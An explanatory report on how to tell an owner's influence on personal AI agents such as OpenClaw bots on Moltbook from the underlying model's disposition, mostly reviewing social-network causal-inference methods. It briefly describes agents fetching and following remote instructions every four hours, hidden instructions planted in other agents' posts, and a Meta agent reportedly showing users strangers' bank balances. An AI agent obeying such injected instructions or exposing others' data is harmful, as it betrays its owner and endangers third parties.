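# Telling an owner's influence on a personal AI agent from the disposition of its underlying model

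## Personal agents and three explanations of what they do

A personal AI agent is software that acts over time for one person, its owner, who sets it up and runs it. It has access to the owner's instructions, files or accounts, and can answer email, keep a calendar, write code or post on public forums, often while the owner is asleep or busy. Its words and decisions come from a large language model that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has trained and that millions of other people also use.

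This arrangement makes an agent's conduct hard to explain. If an agent insults a stranger or praises a stock, its owner may have caused the behavior, either on purpose or just by giving it years of notes to read. The underlying model may behave that way with any owner. Or certain kinds of people may tend to pick certain kinds of agents and not influence them afterward. The question became practical in early 2026, when thousands of personal agents began to write in public under names that readers could trace to their owners.

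### What an owner sets up

Much of the research concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on a machine the owner controls, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the owner chooses one, such as Claude, a GPT model or DeepSeek. OpenClaw sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. The *underlying model* is that language model as its developer supplies it, after all training and before any owner's set-up. Its *disposition* is what it tends to do across owners and settings without being asked to.

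Most of what an owner adds to an agent is in a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* describes each file. These files and the agent's settings, including the choice of model, make up the agent's *configuration*.

| Part | What it holds | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model setting | The language model the agent runs on | The owner's choice among developers' models |
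| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | A default text, then edits by owner or agent |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities, use of memory | A default text, then edits by owner or agent |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects, up to 4,000 characters | Owner and agent |
| MEMORY.md and daily logs | Lasting facts and decisions; a dated record of each day | Mostly the agent, from its work with the owner |
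| Skills | Instructions for particular tasks or services | Often third parties |
| Scheduled wake-up | When the agent acts unprompted, and on what prompt | A default schedule that the owner can change |

According to OpenClaw's packaged documentation of June 2026, the program copies the main files into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any message, when a session begins. The files change the model's input but not the model itself.

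The owner doesn't write every line in the files, either. A new agent starts with OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which includes the instruction "Have opinions" and an invitation to rewrite the file as the agent learns who it is. An agent that picks arguments on a forum may be following a sentence that OpenClaw's developers wrote and its owner never read, or one that the agent added itself. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week without giving them permission to edit SOUL.md, to keep their personalities from drifting.

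An owner also shapes an agent without editing any files. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that the agent picks up the owner's topics, phrasing and corrections from their ongoing conversation, and that documents on the owner's computer can also influence it if the owner has granted access. A researcher studying agents in real-world use sees very little of this and must infer the rest from the agents' posts and a short public biography.

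Other personal agents in use in late 2026 include Meta's Muse and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw. Nous Research provides a tool that transfers an owner's SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and USER.md from OpenClaw to Hermes, so the same written personality can run in different software.

### Moltbook

Much of the field evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic communities. Under its rules, people may only read. An owner activates an agent by posting a "claim" message on X. Anyone can then use Moltbook's programming interface to look up the agent's recent posts and its owner's X name, biography and follower count. Researchers can therefore compare what an agent writes with what its owner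 writes.

In early February 2026 the forum displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, but Luo and colleagues found only 20,894 that had ever posted, of which 17,745 had a linked X account. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Wiz inspected the database and found about 17,000 human owners behind all the registrations. One researcher, Gal Nagli, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts.

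Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it would buy Moltbook. The forum's team was to join Superintelligence Labs, Meta's newer AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site has kept running, and in June it listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified owner. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised in October), Garcia, Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents.

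### One post, from wake-up to publication

Suppose a cryptocurrency trader runs an OpenClaw agent, and one night in February 2026 the agent posts on Moltbook about the price of bitcoin. The post was triggered by OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes unless the owner has set another interval, and sends the model a standard prompt to look through a task list, HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), this prompt is sent verbatim as a user message, so it appears where the owner's own words normally would. OpenClaw's developers wrote the prompt, and the owner left the timer on.

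The model reads the prompt together with the agent's files, and this is where the owner's influence becomes substantial. For example, the notes on the user may mention a portfolio, and yesterday's log may record a long exchange about trading fees.

The platform can also influence an agent through the agent's task list. To join Moltbook, an owner sends the agent a link to a file of instructions, in which Moltbook's operators ask the agent to add an entry to its own task list. The entry tells it to fetch a page from moltbook.com and follow it if four hours have passed since the last check. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, saw a security risk in a mechanism to "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours", because anyone who took over the site could change the instructions. According to Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party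 summary, the fetched page tells the agent to check messages, read the feed, and consider posting if its last post is more than 24 hours old. So the platform influences whether the agent posts at all and roughly when. The feed also shows the model other agents' writing. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the forum and rose by more than 1,800% within a day, so an agent could well encounter cryptocurrency there without its owner mentioning it.

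The model then writes the post. Moltbook instructs agents to post "when you have something to share", which leaves the topic, tone and community open. The model's disposition and everything it has just read determine these. The agent sends the text to Moltbook's servers with a secret key that identifies it, and the forum publishes the text under the agent's name. The agent may also note the post in its log. If it does, the model's choice stays in the agent's files, where it is later hard to distinguish from something the owner added.

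Moltbook's instructions to agents say that their human can ask for a post at any time, without waiting for the timer, and give "Post about what we did today" as a sample request. DW cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects owners' prompts to range from letting the agent post about anything to ordering it to post on a set topic.

OpenClaw's developers have since replaced the heartbeat. In the November 2026 version, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled checks are ordinary jobs, each with its own prompt and timetable, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs. A new installation runs a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. Studies from the first half of 2026 observed the older heartbeat system.

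### Three explanations that fit the same post

*Owner influence* is the change in an agent's conduct caused by its owner's instructions, data or involvement, with the model held fixed. On this account, the model wrote about the trader's portfolio because the portfolio was in the notes. Given a gardener's notes, the same model would have written about gardening.

*Selection* is resemblance that arises because similar people choose, keep or place similar agents, without steering what those agents do. The trader may have picked a model that other traders recommended, connected the agent to a cryptocurrency community because it was the one they knew, or tried several agents and kept the one that talked about markets. A gardener with the same agent in the same community would have got the same post. Choosing a model also counts as selection, because owner influence takes the model as fixed, so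 an owner who likes bluntness and picks a blunt model has selected the trait.

The remaining explanation is the model's disposition. The model may write about cryptocurrency on this sort of forum for nearly any owner, because it learned from a great deal of text in which people on forums do that. The gardener's agent would then post about bitcoin too, but nobody would remark on it, while the trader's agent would seem to take after its owner.

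These causes can also combine. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that reminds its owner of Islamic prayer times and posts on the forum in the character of a Muslim jurist. The religion plausibly came from the owner's use of the agent. But prayer reminders do not call for legal opinions, so the jurist character may owe as much to a tendency in the model to build a character from whatever is in its context. The owner may also have asked for a jurist. We cannot tell from the posts alone which explanation is correct.

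A study has to rule out several further sources before it can weigh the three explanations at all:

- The owner may have written or dictated the text, which is direct posting. Nagli told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had made a given post.
- The platform's own prompts may have suggested the subject or the act of posting.
- Other agents may have supplied the idea, or even hidden instructions, in posts that the agent read.
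- Somebody other than the owner may have been in control. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* concerned a misconfiguration through which outsiders could post whatever they wanted under an agent's name.

Outside events also make an owner's influence harder to identify. If bitcoin crashes on a Tuesday, the trader writes about it on X and an agent with access to the news may write about it on Moltbook, without either influencing the other. The crash is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them correlated. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted variables could drive both an owner's behaviour and the agent's.

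Default files and platform prompts need particular care because they give many agents the same wording. A sentence in a shared template could make agents with many different owners behave alike, so similar behavior alone does not show that the model is the cause.

### Why agents differ, and why one agent did one thing

Discussions of personal agents often merge two questions: why agents differ from one another, and why a particular agent did a particular thing. The same facts can lead to opposite answers to these questions.

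Owner influence can explain all of the difference in how often two groups of agents post about a topic, even if most of the posts would have appeared without it. Suppose every agent runs on the same model, with the same default files and platform prompts. Cryptocurrency is the subject of 30% of posts by traders' agents and 20% of posts by everyone else's agents, and owner influence produces the entire gap. The model explains none of the gap, because it is the same in both groups. But if the traders' influence only ever adds cryptocurrency posts, then of the 30 in every 100 posts by their agents, 20 would have appeared under other owners as well. A cryptocurrency post drawn at random from those 30 therefore has a two-in-three chance of being one that would have existed without the trader's influence.

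If every agent posted about cryptocurrency at the same rate, comparing owners would reveal no differences between their agents, even though the model's disposition might be the reason for every post. When one owner in ten thousand instructs an agent to harass somebody, that instruction fully explains the harassment but barely changes any statistic about owners in general. The overall resemblance between owners and agents, whether strong or weak, therefore does not establish whether a particular owner is responsible for what an agent did.

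The share of variation attributed to the model also depends on which agents are in the sample. It is zero when all the agents run on the same model. Adding agents that run on other models may raise it, even though the original agents have not changed.

Evaluators, developers and platform operators need answers to different questions about an agent's conduct. Evaluators test models for dangerous tendencies, so they want to know a model's disposition. They can misjudge it because a test of the bare model may miss conduct that appears only once an owner's files are in place, and bad conduct reported from the field may come from the files alone. Developers have to decide whether to retrain a model or rewrite a default instruction such as "Have opinions". Moltbook's rule that "Humans own their bot's behavior" makes owners accountable for their agents' posts, but its operators can't use the rule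 to decide whether to ban one account or change the instructions that all agents fetch.

People who assign legal responsibility need to know what caused a particular act. In November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse over reports that it had shown users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). A user's own instructions or data seem unlikely to explain why a stranger's balance appeared. The cause could still be the underlying model, the software that Meta built around it, or the way the company stores and separates its users' data.

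## Why resemblance alone cannot prove influence: results from social network theory

Social scientists were trying to separate influence from selection long before personal AI agents existed. They studied friends, classmates and neighbors, who tend to resemble each other in many ways. The resemblance may come from *social contagion*, in which one person's behavior causes the same behavior in someone tied to them. But *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other, also produces resemblance. Larger samples often don't help to tell the two apart, because the problem is one of *identification*, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine the answer to a causal question.

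### Manski's reflection problem

The simplest case is one in which people belong to groups and each group's average behavior may influence its members. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1993, asked what anyone could learn from data on behavior in such groups. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, gave a fuller version of the model, with school achievement as the example. Pupils in one school might get similar scores for three reasons:

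- *Endogenous effects*: a pupil's score depends on the other pupils' scores. This is contagion.
- *Contextual effects*: a pupil's score depends on the other pupils' backgrounds, such as their parents' income, whatever scores those pupils get.
- *Correlated effects*: the pupils don't influence each other at all, but they have the same teachers or come from similar families.

In a linear model, each reason gets its own coefficient:

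y = α + βȳ + γz̄ + δx + ηz + u

Here y is a pupil's score, z is the pupil's own family background, ȳ and z̄ are the school averages of y and z, x stands for features of the school, and u is everything unmeasured. Contagion is β, the contextual effect is γ, the correlated effects are δ, and the effect of the pupil's own background is η.

The trouble is that ȳ is just the average of the scores on the left-hand side. Averaging the whole equation over the school gives ȳ = α + βȳ + γz̄ + δx + ηz̄, and as long as β is not 1, this has one solution:

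ȳ = [α + (γ + η)z̄ + δx] / (1 − β)

The average score is therefore an exact linear function of z̄ and x, which are already in the model. Substituting it back into the first equation removes ȳ altogether:

y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]z̄ + [δ/(1 − β)]x + ηz

Even with unlimited data, a regression recovers at most the four coefficients in this last equation. The model has five unknowns, so many combinations of values fit the data equally well.

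Suppose scores rise by one point for each unit of a pupil's own background and by another point for each unit of the school's average background. A contextual effect of 1 with no contagion (β = 0, γ = 1) would produce this pattern, and so would contagion of 0.5 with no contextual effect (β = 0.5, γ = 0). Suppose a school then tutors half of its pupils, which directly raises their scores by 10 points. The other half gain nothing if there is no contagion, but with contagion of 0.5, the gains feed back through the school average until the untutored pupils have gained 5 points and the tutored pupils 15. A researcher could not have predicted which of these would happen from any amount of data on the schools before the tutoring.

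Manski called this the reflection problem because the group average reflects the same behavior it is supposed to explain. The data can still show that some social effect exists, because a nonzero coefficient on z̄ means that β and γ are not both zero. Even this conclusion requires that the characteristics that define the groups be "moderately" related to those that directly affect the outcome, neither independent of them nor a function of them.

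Detecting influence also requires knowing who is in each person's peer group. Manski described a researcher who has data on pupils' ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that pupils follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit a model in which peers determine everything and ability has no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that pupils follow everyone of their own ethnicity, the same data will fit a model with no peer influence.

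### Friends of friends

In Manski's groups everybody influences everybody else, but most people have their own set of friends. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) showed in *Identification of peer effects through social networks* that this difference is usually enough to separate endogenous from contextual effects.

Suppose Ben influences Ann and Cara influences Ben, but Cara has no direct influence on Ann. Cara's family background can then affect Ann's behavior only through Ben's behavior. If Ann's behavior still varies with Cara's background after controlling for Ann's and Ben's own backgrounds, Ben's behavior must be influencing Ann's. Cara's background serves as an *instrumental variable*, which changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

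In general, let G be a matrix that averages over each person's friends, so that G² averages over friends of friends. Endogenous and contextual effects are identified if the identity matrix I, G and G² are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and if friends' backgrounds have some net effect on behavior. In Manski's groups, a person's friends and friends of friends are the same people, so G² equals G and the condition fails. One open chain like Ann, Ben and Cara is enough to satisfy it. If everyone in a network also shares an unmeasured influence, such as the same teachers, then I, G, G² and G³ must all be linearly independent. They are whenever two people in the network are at least three steps apart.

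Bramoullé and colleagues applied the method to a survey of American adolescents and found that students took part in more sports, arts and social activities when their friends did. They also explained that if popular students befriend each other and join more clubs, and nobody has measured popularity, the estimates will be wrong however large the sample. A later survey, *Peer Effects in Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2019), repeats that network structure solves the reflection problem only once a researcher has dealt with correlated effects. The method can distinguish contagion from contextual effects, but not from homophily on a hidden trait.

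### The hidden trait behind the tie

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) discusses hidden traits using the example of two friends, Ian and Joey. Joey jumps off a bridge and then Ian does. Ian may have copied Joey, which would be contagion. The two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a thrill-seeking nature that also makes them jump off bridges. Or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey would keep Ian on the bridge only if the cause was contagion.

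Shalizi and Thomas drew a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. It has these arrows:

- Each person has a lasting hidden trait that affects that person's behavior at every date.
- Both people's hidden traits affect whether a tie forms between them.
- Each person's behavior at one date affects that person's behavior at the next.
- If there is a tie, Joey's behavior at one date may affect Ian's at the next. This arrow is contagion, and the question is whether it exists.

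Even without the contagion arrow, a path connects Joey's past behavior to Ian's present behavior. It runs from Joey's behavior back to Joey's trait, on to the tie, back to Ian's trait, and from there to Ian's behavior. In the general population this path is closed because the two traits are unrelated. But the tie is a *collider*, a common effect of two causes, and unrelated causes become related among cases where their common effect has occurred. Every analysis of pairs of friends is restricted to such cases, as Ogburn (2017) notes in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, and this restriction opens the path.

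For example, suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, and that 9% of pairs who match on this trait become friends, compared with 1% of pairs who don't. If Joey and Ian are picked at random, knowing that Joey is a thrill-seeker leaves Ian's chance of being one at 50%. If we also know that they are friends, Ian's chance rises to 90%, because nine in ten pairs of friends match.

The usual remedy is to control for past behavior, on the assumption that Ian's earlier behavior already reflects whatever he and Joey have in common. Suppose that thrill-seekers jump in any given summer with probability one half, other people never jump, and nobody influences anybody. Among pairs in which Ian did not jump last summer, the chance that he jumps this summer is about 41% if Joey jumped and about 11% if Joey did not. A researcher who controlled for Ian's past behavior would still find what looks like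 a large effect of Joey's example.

The control fails because one summer without a jump is weak evidence about Ian's nature. A longer record would shrink the gap in this example, but not in general. Ogburn describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries forced them both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months, and Lee only toward the end of the year. Their earlier weights don't reflect the injuries, so controlling for those weights still leaves Lee seeming to follow Pat. Controlling for past behavior removes the confounding only if that behavior captures everything the hidden trait contributes to present behavior. Shalizi and Thomas also show that adding a third person, letting ties change over time, or assuming that all the relationships are linear does not remove it.

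### Two simulations

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used the direction of friendships to look for contagion in a study of obesity, though other researchers disputed their conclusions. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while their similarity is the same in both directions. By this reasoning, a stronger association from the named friend to the namer than in the reverse direction would suggest contagion.

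Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on 400 simulated people who had no influence on each other. Each person received a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Pairs became potential friends with a probability that fell from 50% for identical traits to about 5% for opposite extremes. Everyone then named one potential friend, preferring people with traits near 0.5. Each person's outcome started at (trait − 0.5)³ plus a little noise, and at each of two later steps it rose by 0.4 times the trait, again with noise. Shalizi and Thomas then regressed each person's final outcome on that person's previous outcome and on the two earlier outcomes of the friend they had named and of anyone who had named them.

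They repeated this simulation 5,000 times with new people and ties. The coefficient on the named friend's most recent outcome should have centered on zero, but it was below zero in 4,010 of the runs. The difference between the two directions was positive in about 77% of runs, where a valid test would have given about 50%. Mutual friendships showed the largest combined effect, a pattern Christakis and Fowler had cited as evidence of influence.

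The asymmetry arises because the people whom others name are closer to the middle of the scale than the people who name them, and because the trait affects the outcome differently in different parts of the scale. Ogburn illustrates that being someone's closest match need not be mutual. Lee may be more like Pat than anyone else Pat knows, while Lee knows someone who is a closer match than Pat. Shalizi and Thomas did not choose their numbers to maximize the effect, and controlling for more past outcomes reduced the asymmetry but did not remove it.

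Their other simulation did the reverse, with real contagion and a trait that had no effect on behavior. People had one of two fixed social types and mostly had ties within their own type. Each person started with red or black, chosen by a fair coin flip. At every step, one randomly chosen person copied the color of a randomly chosen neighbor or, very occasionally, took the opposite color. After 3,000 steps, color was visibly associated with type. A regression of color on type gave a statistically significant coefficient, which later became significant with the opposite sign. The deviations were much smaller in a comparison network where people had the same average number of ties but formed them regardless of type.

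Neighbors copy each other's colors and are mostly of the same type, so type predicts color even though it doesn't influence anyone's choice. A researcher who surveyed them at the right moment could easily mistake this pattern for a preference for red among people of one type. The two simulations and the graph suggest that whenever any two of homophily, contagion and an effect of the trait on behavior are present, the data will tend to look as though the third is present too.

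### What "generically confounded" means

The claim in the title of Shalizi and Thomas's paper is about identification. If a hidden trait may affect both ties and behavior, and nothing restricts the form of these effects, then even unlimited data on who is tied to whom and what each person did would be compatible with both contagion and its absence. "Generically" means that this problem is the normal case, not one that arises only for a few special parameter values.

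The result does not imply that contagion is rare or weak, or that homophily explains any particular finding. It also does not apply to experiments in which a researcher changes one person's behavior and observes the other's. Judging whether a given study has the problem requires knowledge of its subject. For some infectious diseases, researchers may be able to list every trait that affects both contact and infection, but Ogburn considers this nearly impossible for body weight.

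The graph also leaves out shared surroundings, which can make it look as if one friend influenced the other, just as a bitcoin crash can make it look as if an owner influenced their agent. In Ogburn's example, fast-food restaurants replace a neighborhood's grocery store and gym, and two friends who live there gain weight, one sooner than the other.

Shalizi and Thomas made three suggestions for further work. In one, a researcher ignores the ties, splits the population into random halves, tries to predict one half's behavior from the other half's earlier behavior, and averages the results over many splits. Because the researcher never selects on a tie, the path through the collider stays closed, and under their causal graph any predictive success must come from contagion. However, the test has little statistical power, and it fails if one person's trait can directly affect another's behavior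 or if an outside event affected many people over several dates. The other two suggestions were to place bounds on the effect and to use communities in the network as a stand-in for the hidden trait.

### Measuring the trait

The most direct remedy is to measure the hidden variables. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it is enough to observe either everything through which the hidden trait affects behavior or everything through which it affects ties. They discuss a study in which Sinan Aral and colleagues matched users of an instant-messaging program on 46 characteristics to examine how an online service spread among them. If any other trait affected both friendship and adoption, its effect would still have been counted as contagion.

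Recent methods still have this requirement. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, studied whether a text-message service for contacting officials increased political participation among 3,018 residents of 16 Ugandan villages, 135 of whom had adopted it. Community leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, so ties clearly depended on things that also affect participation. Liu's basic method assumes that the measured characteristics account for this dependence, which Liu concedes is a strong requirement.

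Measurement error is a further problem. If a person's own background is measured with error, the average background of that person's friends can act as a second, better measurement of it, because errors partly cancel in the average. The regression then attributes an effect of the person's own background to the friends. Bramoullé and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, credit the economist Joshua Angrist with emphasizing this problem.

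Other researchers look for a comparison in which influence is impossible. In a study of how a wife's death affects her husband, Felix Elwert and Christakis used ex-wives. A man presumably resembles his former wife about as much as his current one, so the association between an ex-wife's death and his own outcome indicates how much similarity alone can produce. This assumes that the similarity is equal and that an ex-wife's death has no influence of its own. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) presents such "negative controls" and instrumental variables as the two main approaches to hidden confounding in networks.

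Assigning people to each other at random removes homophily, but it doesn't show which of a peer's traits causes an effect. Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of students paired at random with roommates, some of whom smoke. If students whose roommates smoke get worse grades, then having such a roommate lowers grades. But smoking may not be the reason, since smokers may also drink more or study less.

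### Bounds

A researcher who cannot determine an effect may still show that it lies within some range. If the range excludes zero, homophily cannot be the whole explanation. Shalizi and Thomas showed why an ordinary regression coefficient is not enough to establish such a range. They found that when all relationships are linear and the variables are normally distributed, the apparent effect produced by homophily is the product of three numbers: the strength of the link from Joey's trait to Joey's behavior, the correlation between the two friends' traits, and the strength of the link from Ian's trait to Ian's behavior. With values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the apparent effect is about 0.29. All three numbers involve the hidden trait, so a skeptic can choose them to match whatever coefficient the researcher reports.

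Useful bounds therefore require outside information that limits how strong homophily or the trait's effects can be. Shalizi and Thomas thought that a very large asymmetry between people who name a friend and the friends they name might one day count as evidence of influence, if someone could calculate the largest asymmetry possible without influence. *Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) cites work by Mert Demirer that derives partial answers of this kind for linear models with homophily.

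### Inferring the trait from the network

If people choose friends who resemble them, the pattern of ties contains information about the hidden trait. In *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, Shalizi and McFowland (2016) worked out when this information is enough to estimate influence. They assume that each person has a location in a hidden social space, and that this location captures everything about the person that affects their ties. The researcher estimates these locations from the whole network, then regresses each person's behavior on their own past behavior, their neighbors' past behavior and their estimated location. Once Ian's location is known, his tie to Joey provides no further information about Ian's trait, so the path through the collider closes.

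Shalizi and McFowland proved that this works in two kinds of network. In the first, people belong to a fixed number of communities, and the chance of a tie depends only on which communities the two people are in. The probability of placing even one person in the wrong community shrinks exponentially as the network grows. In the second, locations are points in a continuous space, and ties become less likely with distance. In both cases the estimate of contagion converges on the true value. Shalizi and McFowland did not know how to estimate locations well enough for networks in general.

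The proofs need two further assumptions, which Shalizi and McFowland describe as "essentially behavioral rather than statistical". First, any lasting trait that affects behavior but is not part of a person's location must be unrelated to that location. Second, once the estimated location is known, a neighbor's behavior must give no further information about the person's remaining traits. Statistical tests on the network cannot establish either assumption, so a researcher has to argue for them from knowledge of the people involved.

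The community result also assumes that the chance of a tie stays constant as the network grows, so a person in a network ten times larger would have ten times as many friends. Few human networks are like that. *Improving control over unobservables with network data* develops a method for sparse networks, where people have few ties relative to the network's size, but it has to assume a particular structure for how ties form. Assuming the wrong structure can do harm; Shalizi and Thomas had already warned that sorting people into simple communities might make the confounding worse if the real network is organized differently.

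Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, extends the approach to several networks at once, allows for uncertainty in the estimated locations, and applies it to advice-seeking among secondary-school teachers. Liu also used estimated positions for the Ugandan villages, as a compromise between measuring every relevant characteristic and ignoring the hidden ones. Liu justifies this with an argument about large groups but does not prove it.

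## How contagion studies fared when they were checked

The best-known attempt to detect social contagion in observational data is *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007). It reported that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by more than half when a friend became obese. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists then spent years checking the result.

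### The obesity study

The data came from the Framingham Heart Study, a medical study that began in 1948. Its staff kept handwritten sheets listing each participant's relatives and at least one close friend, so that they could find participants again. Christakis and Fowler used these sheets to build a network of 12,067 people, covering seven rounds of examinations between 1971 and 2003, and analyzed the weight of 5,124 of them. Family ties were plentiful, but the network contained only 3,604 friendships, or 0.7 per person analyzed.

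Christakis and Fowler first compared the real network with simulated ones in which they kept every tie but shuffled who was obese. People with a direct tie to an obese person were about 45% more likely to be obese in the real network than in the shuffled ones. The excess was about 20% for friends of friends and 10% at three steps, and it vanished at four. Obese people were therefore clustered, but the comparison can't show why.

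To find the cause, they used a regression. Suppose Ian named Joey as a friend. The log-odds that Ian is obese at one examination are

α + β₁(Joey obese now) + β₂(Joey obese last time) + β₃(Ian obese last time) + terms for Ian's age, sex and education and for the examination

Christakis and Fowler took β₁ as the measure of influence. They included β₂ to account for homophily and β₃ to account for Ian's genes and other lasting tendencies.

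| Who becomes obese | Increase in the other person's risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual friend | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| Friend whom the person named | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Friend who named the person, but not the reverse | Not significant | |
| Adult sibling | 40% | 21% to 60% |
| Spouse | 37% | 7% to 73% |
| Immediate neighbor | No effect seen | |

They had two arguments against a shared environment as the explanation. First, if a new restaurant made both friends gain weight, it should not matter which of them had named the other, but it did. Second, neighbors seemed to have no effect, while friends who lived hundreds of miles apart resembled each other as much as friends who lived close together.

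### Objections to the statistics

Lyons (2011), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, disputed nearly every step of Christakis and Fowler's argument. Their argument from direction requires the 57% figure to differ from the figure for friends who did the naming. That second figure was 13%, with an interval of roughly −28% to 68%. Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, so the difference could be due to chance. Christakis and Fowler had treated an effect they could not distinguish from zero as if it were zero.

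Lyons also argued that homophily or shared surroundings would produce the same ordering, with mutual friends most alike. Shalizi and Thomas had found a similar asymmetry in simulated people who never influenced each other. In their reply, *Social Contagion Theory* (2013), Christakis and Fowler pointed out that the ordering recurred across many behaviors and in two data sets. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out homophily, which would also produce the ordering repeatedly.

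Lyons also objected that the regression contradicts itself. Suppose Ian named Joey as a friend, but Joey named somebody else. Ian's equation then includes Joey's current obesity, with coefficient β₁, but Joey's equation does not include Ian's current obesity. Both equations hold everyone else's obesity fixed, and the odds ratio between two yes-or-no variables is the same whichever one is predicted from the other. The logarithm of that ratio is β₁ according to Ian's equation and zero according to Joey's. The model can therefore be true only if β₁ is zero, but Christakis and Fowler estimated a nonzero value.

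VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests* that the regression can still give a valid test of whether contagion is zero, even if its estimates and intervals are wrong. The researcher has to use the friend's weight from one examination earlier, which effectively removes the contradiction under the hypothesis of no contagion. The added lag does not remove confounding by hidden traits. Christakis and Fowler said that their models with extra lags had less statistical power but typically gave effects of similar size.

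The intervals have a separate problem, because people in a network do not provide independent evidence. Ogburn measures this with an effective sample size, n/(1 + b/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the outcome and b is the sum of a person's covariances with everyone else, averaged over people. Suppose 1,000 people belong to friend groups of five, and any two outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Then b is 2σ², and the 1,000 people provide about as much information about their average as 333 independent people would. A correct interval for that average would be about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

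Friendships that end can also bias estimates of influence. Christakis and Fowler analyzed only pairs who had a tie at two successive examinations. If friends whose weights diverge are more likely to stop being friends, the remaining pairs will have changed together even without influence. Noel and Nyhan simulated this in *The "Unfriending" Problem* (2010). The estimates of influence were unbiased when similarity did not affect which friendships lasted, and became increasingly too high as similarity had more effect. Christakis and Fowler replied that Framingham friendships changed too little to cause much bias of this kind.

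The most consequential disagreement was over β₂, the control for homophily. Lyons noticed that β₁ and β₂ summed to about zero, which would oddly mean that homophily makes friends differ. Christakis and Fowler read the regression more naturally, as measuring the effect of a *change* in the friend's weight. If β₂ equals −β₁, the two terms combine into β₁ times the change in Joey's obesity. But a hidden trait can also make two friends change together, as when both have recently given up running. Christakis and Fowler conceded that their control would not fully account for unmeasured traits that vary over time and affect weight, such as an intention to diet.

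### Acne, headaches and height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the same kind of regression to outcomes that friends should not be able to pass on. Their samples were 4,300 to 5,400 people who had named a friend in a survey of American adolescents. A friend's acne was associated with 1.62 times the odds of having acne (95% interval 0.91 to 2.89), and a friend's headaches with 1.47 times the odds of having headaches (0.93 to 2.33). Each extra inch in a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the respondent's own.

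An outcome like this is a *negative control*. Jens Hainmueller, in the blog post *Is Height Contagious?* (2009), compared it to a placebo. If friends cannot transmit acne, a regression that appears to show transmission has picked up something else, which may also have inflated the result for obesity. In a study of personal agents, a trait that no owner could pass on to an agent would serve the same purpose.

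This reasoning works only if the control outcome cannot spread and the hidden causes that could bias the main result also affect the control. If weight depends on shared body norms and acne does not, finding no apparent spread of acne does not make the weight result more credible.

Christakis and Fowler disputed the first condition. They argued that a teenager might learn from a friend how to treat acne, or feel freer to complain of headaches when a friend does. Height could also spread a little among adolescents who share smoking, eating and exercise habits, and the adolescents in this survey had reported their own heights. Christakis and Fowler also noted that the acne and headache results were not significant at the usual 5% level, since both intervals include an odds ratio of 1. They are right that these two results are weak evidence, but the acne interval reaches 2.89, so it does not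 rule out a large effect, and the interval for height excludes zero.

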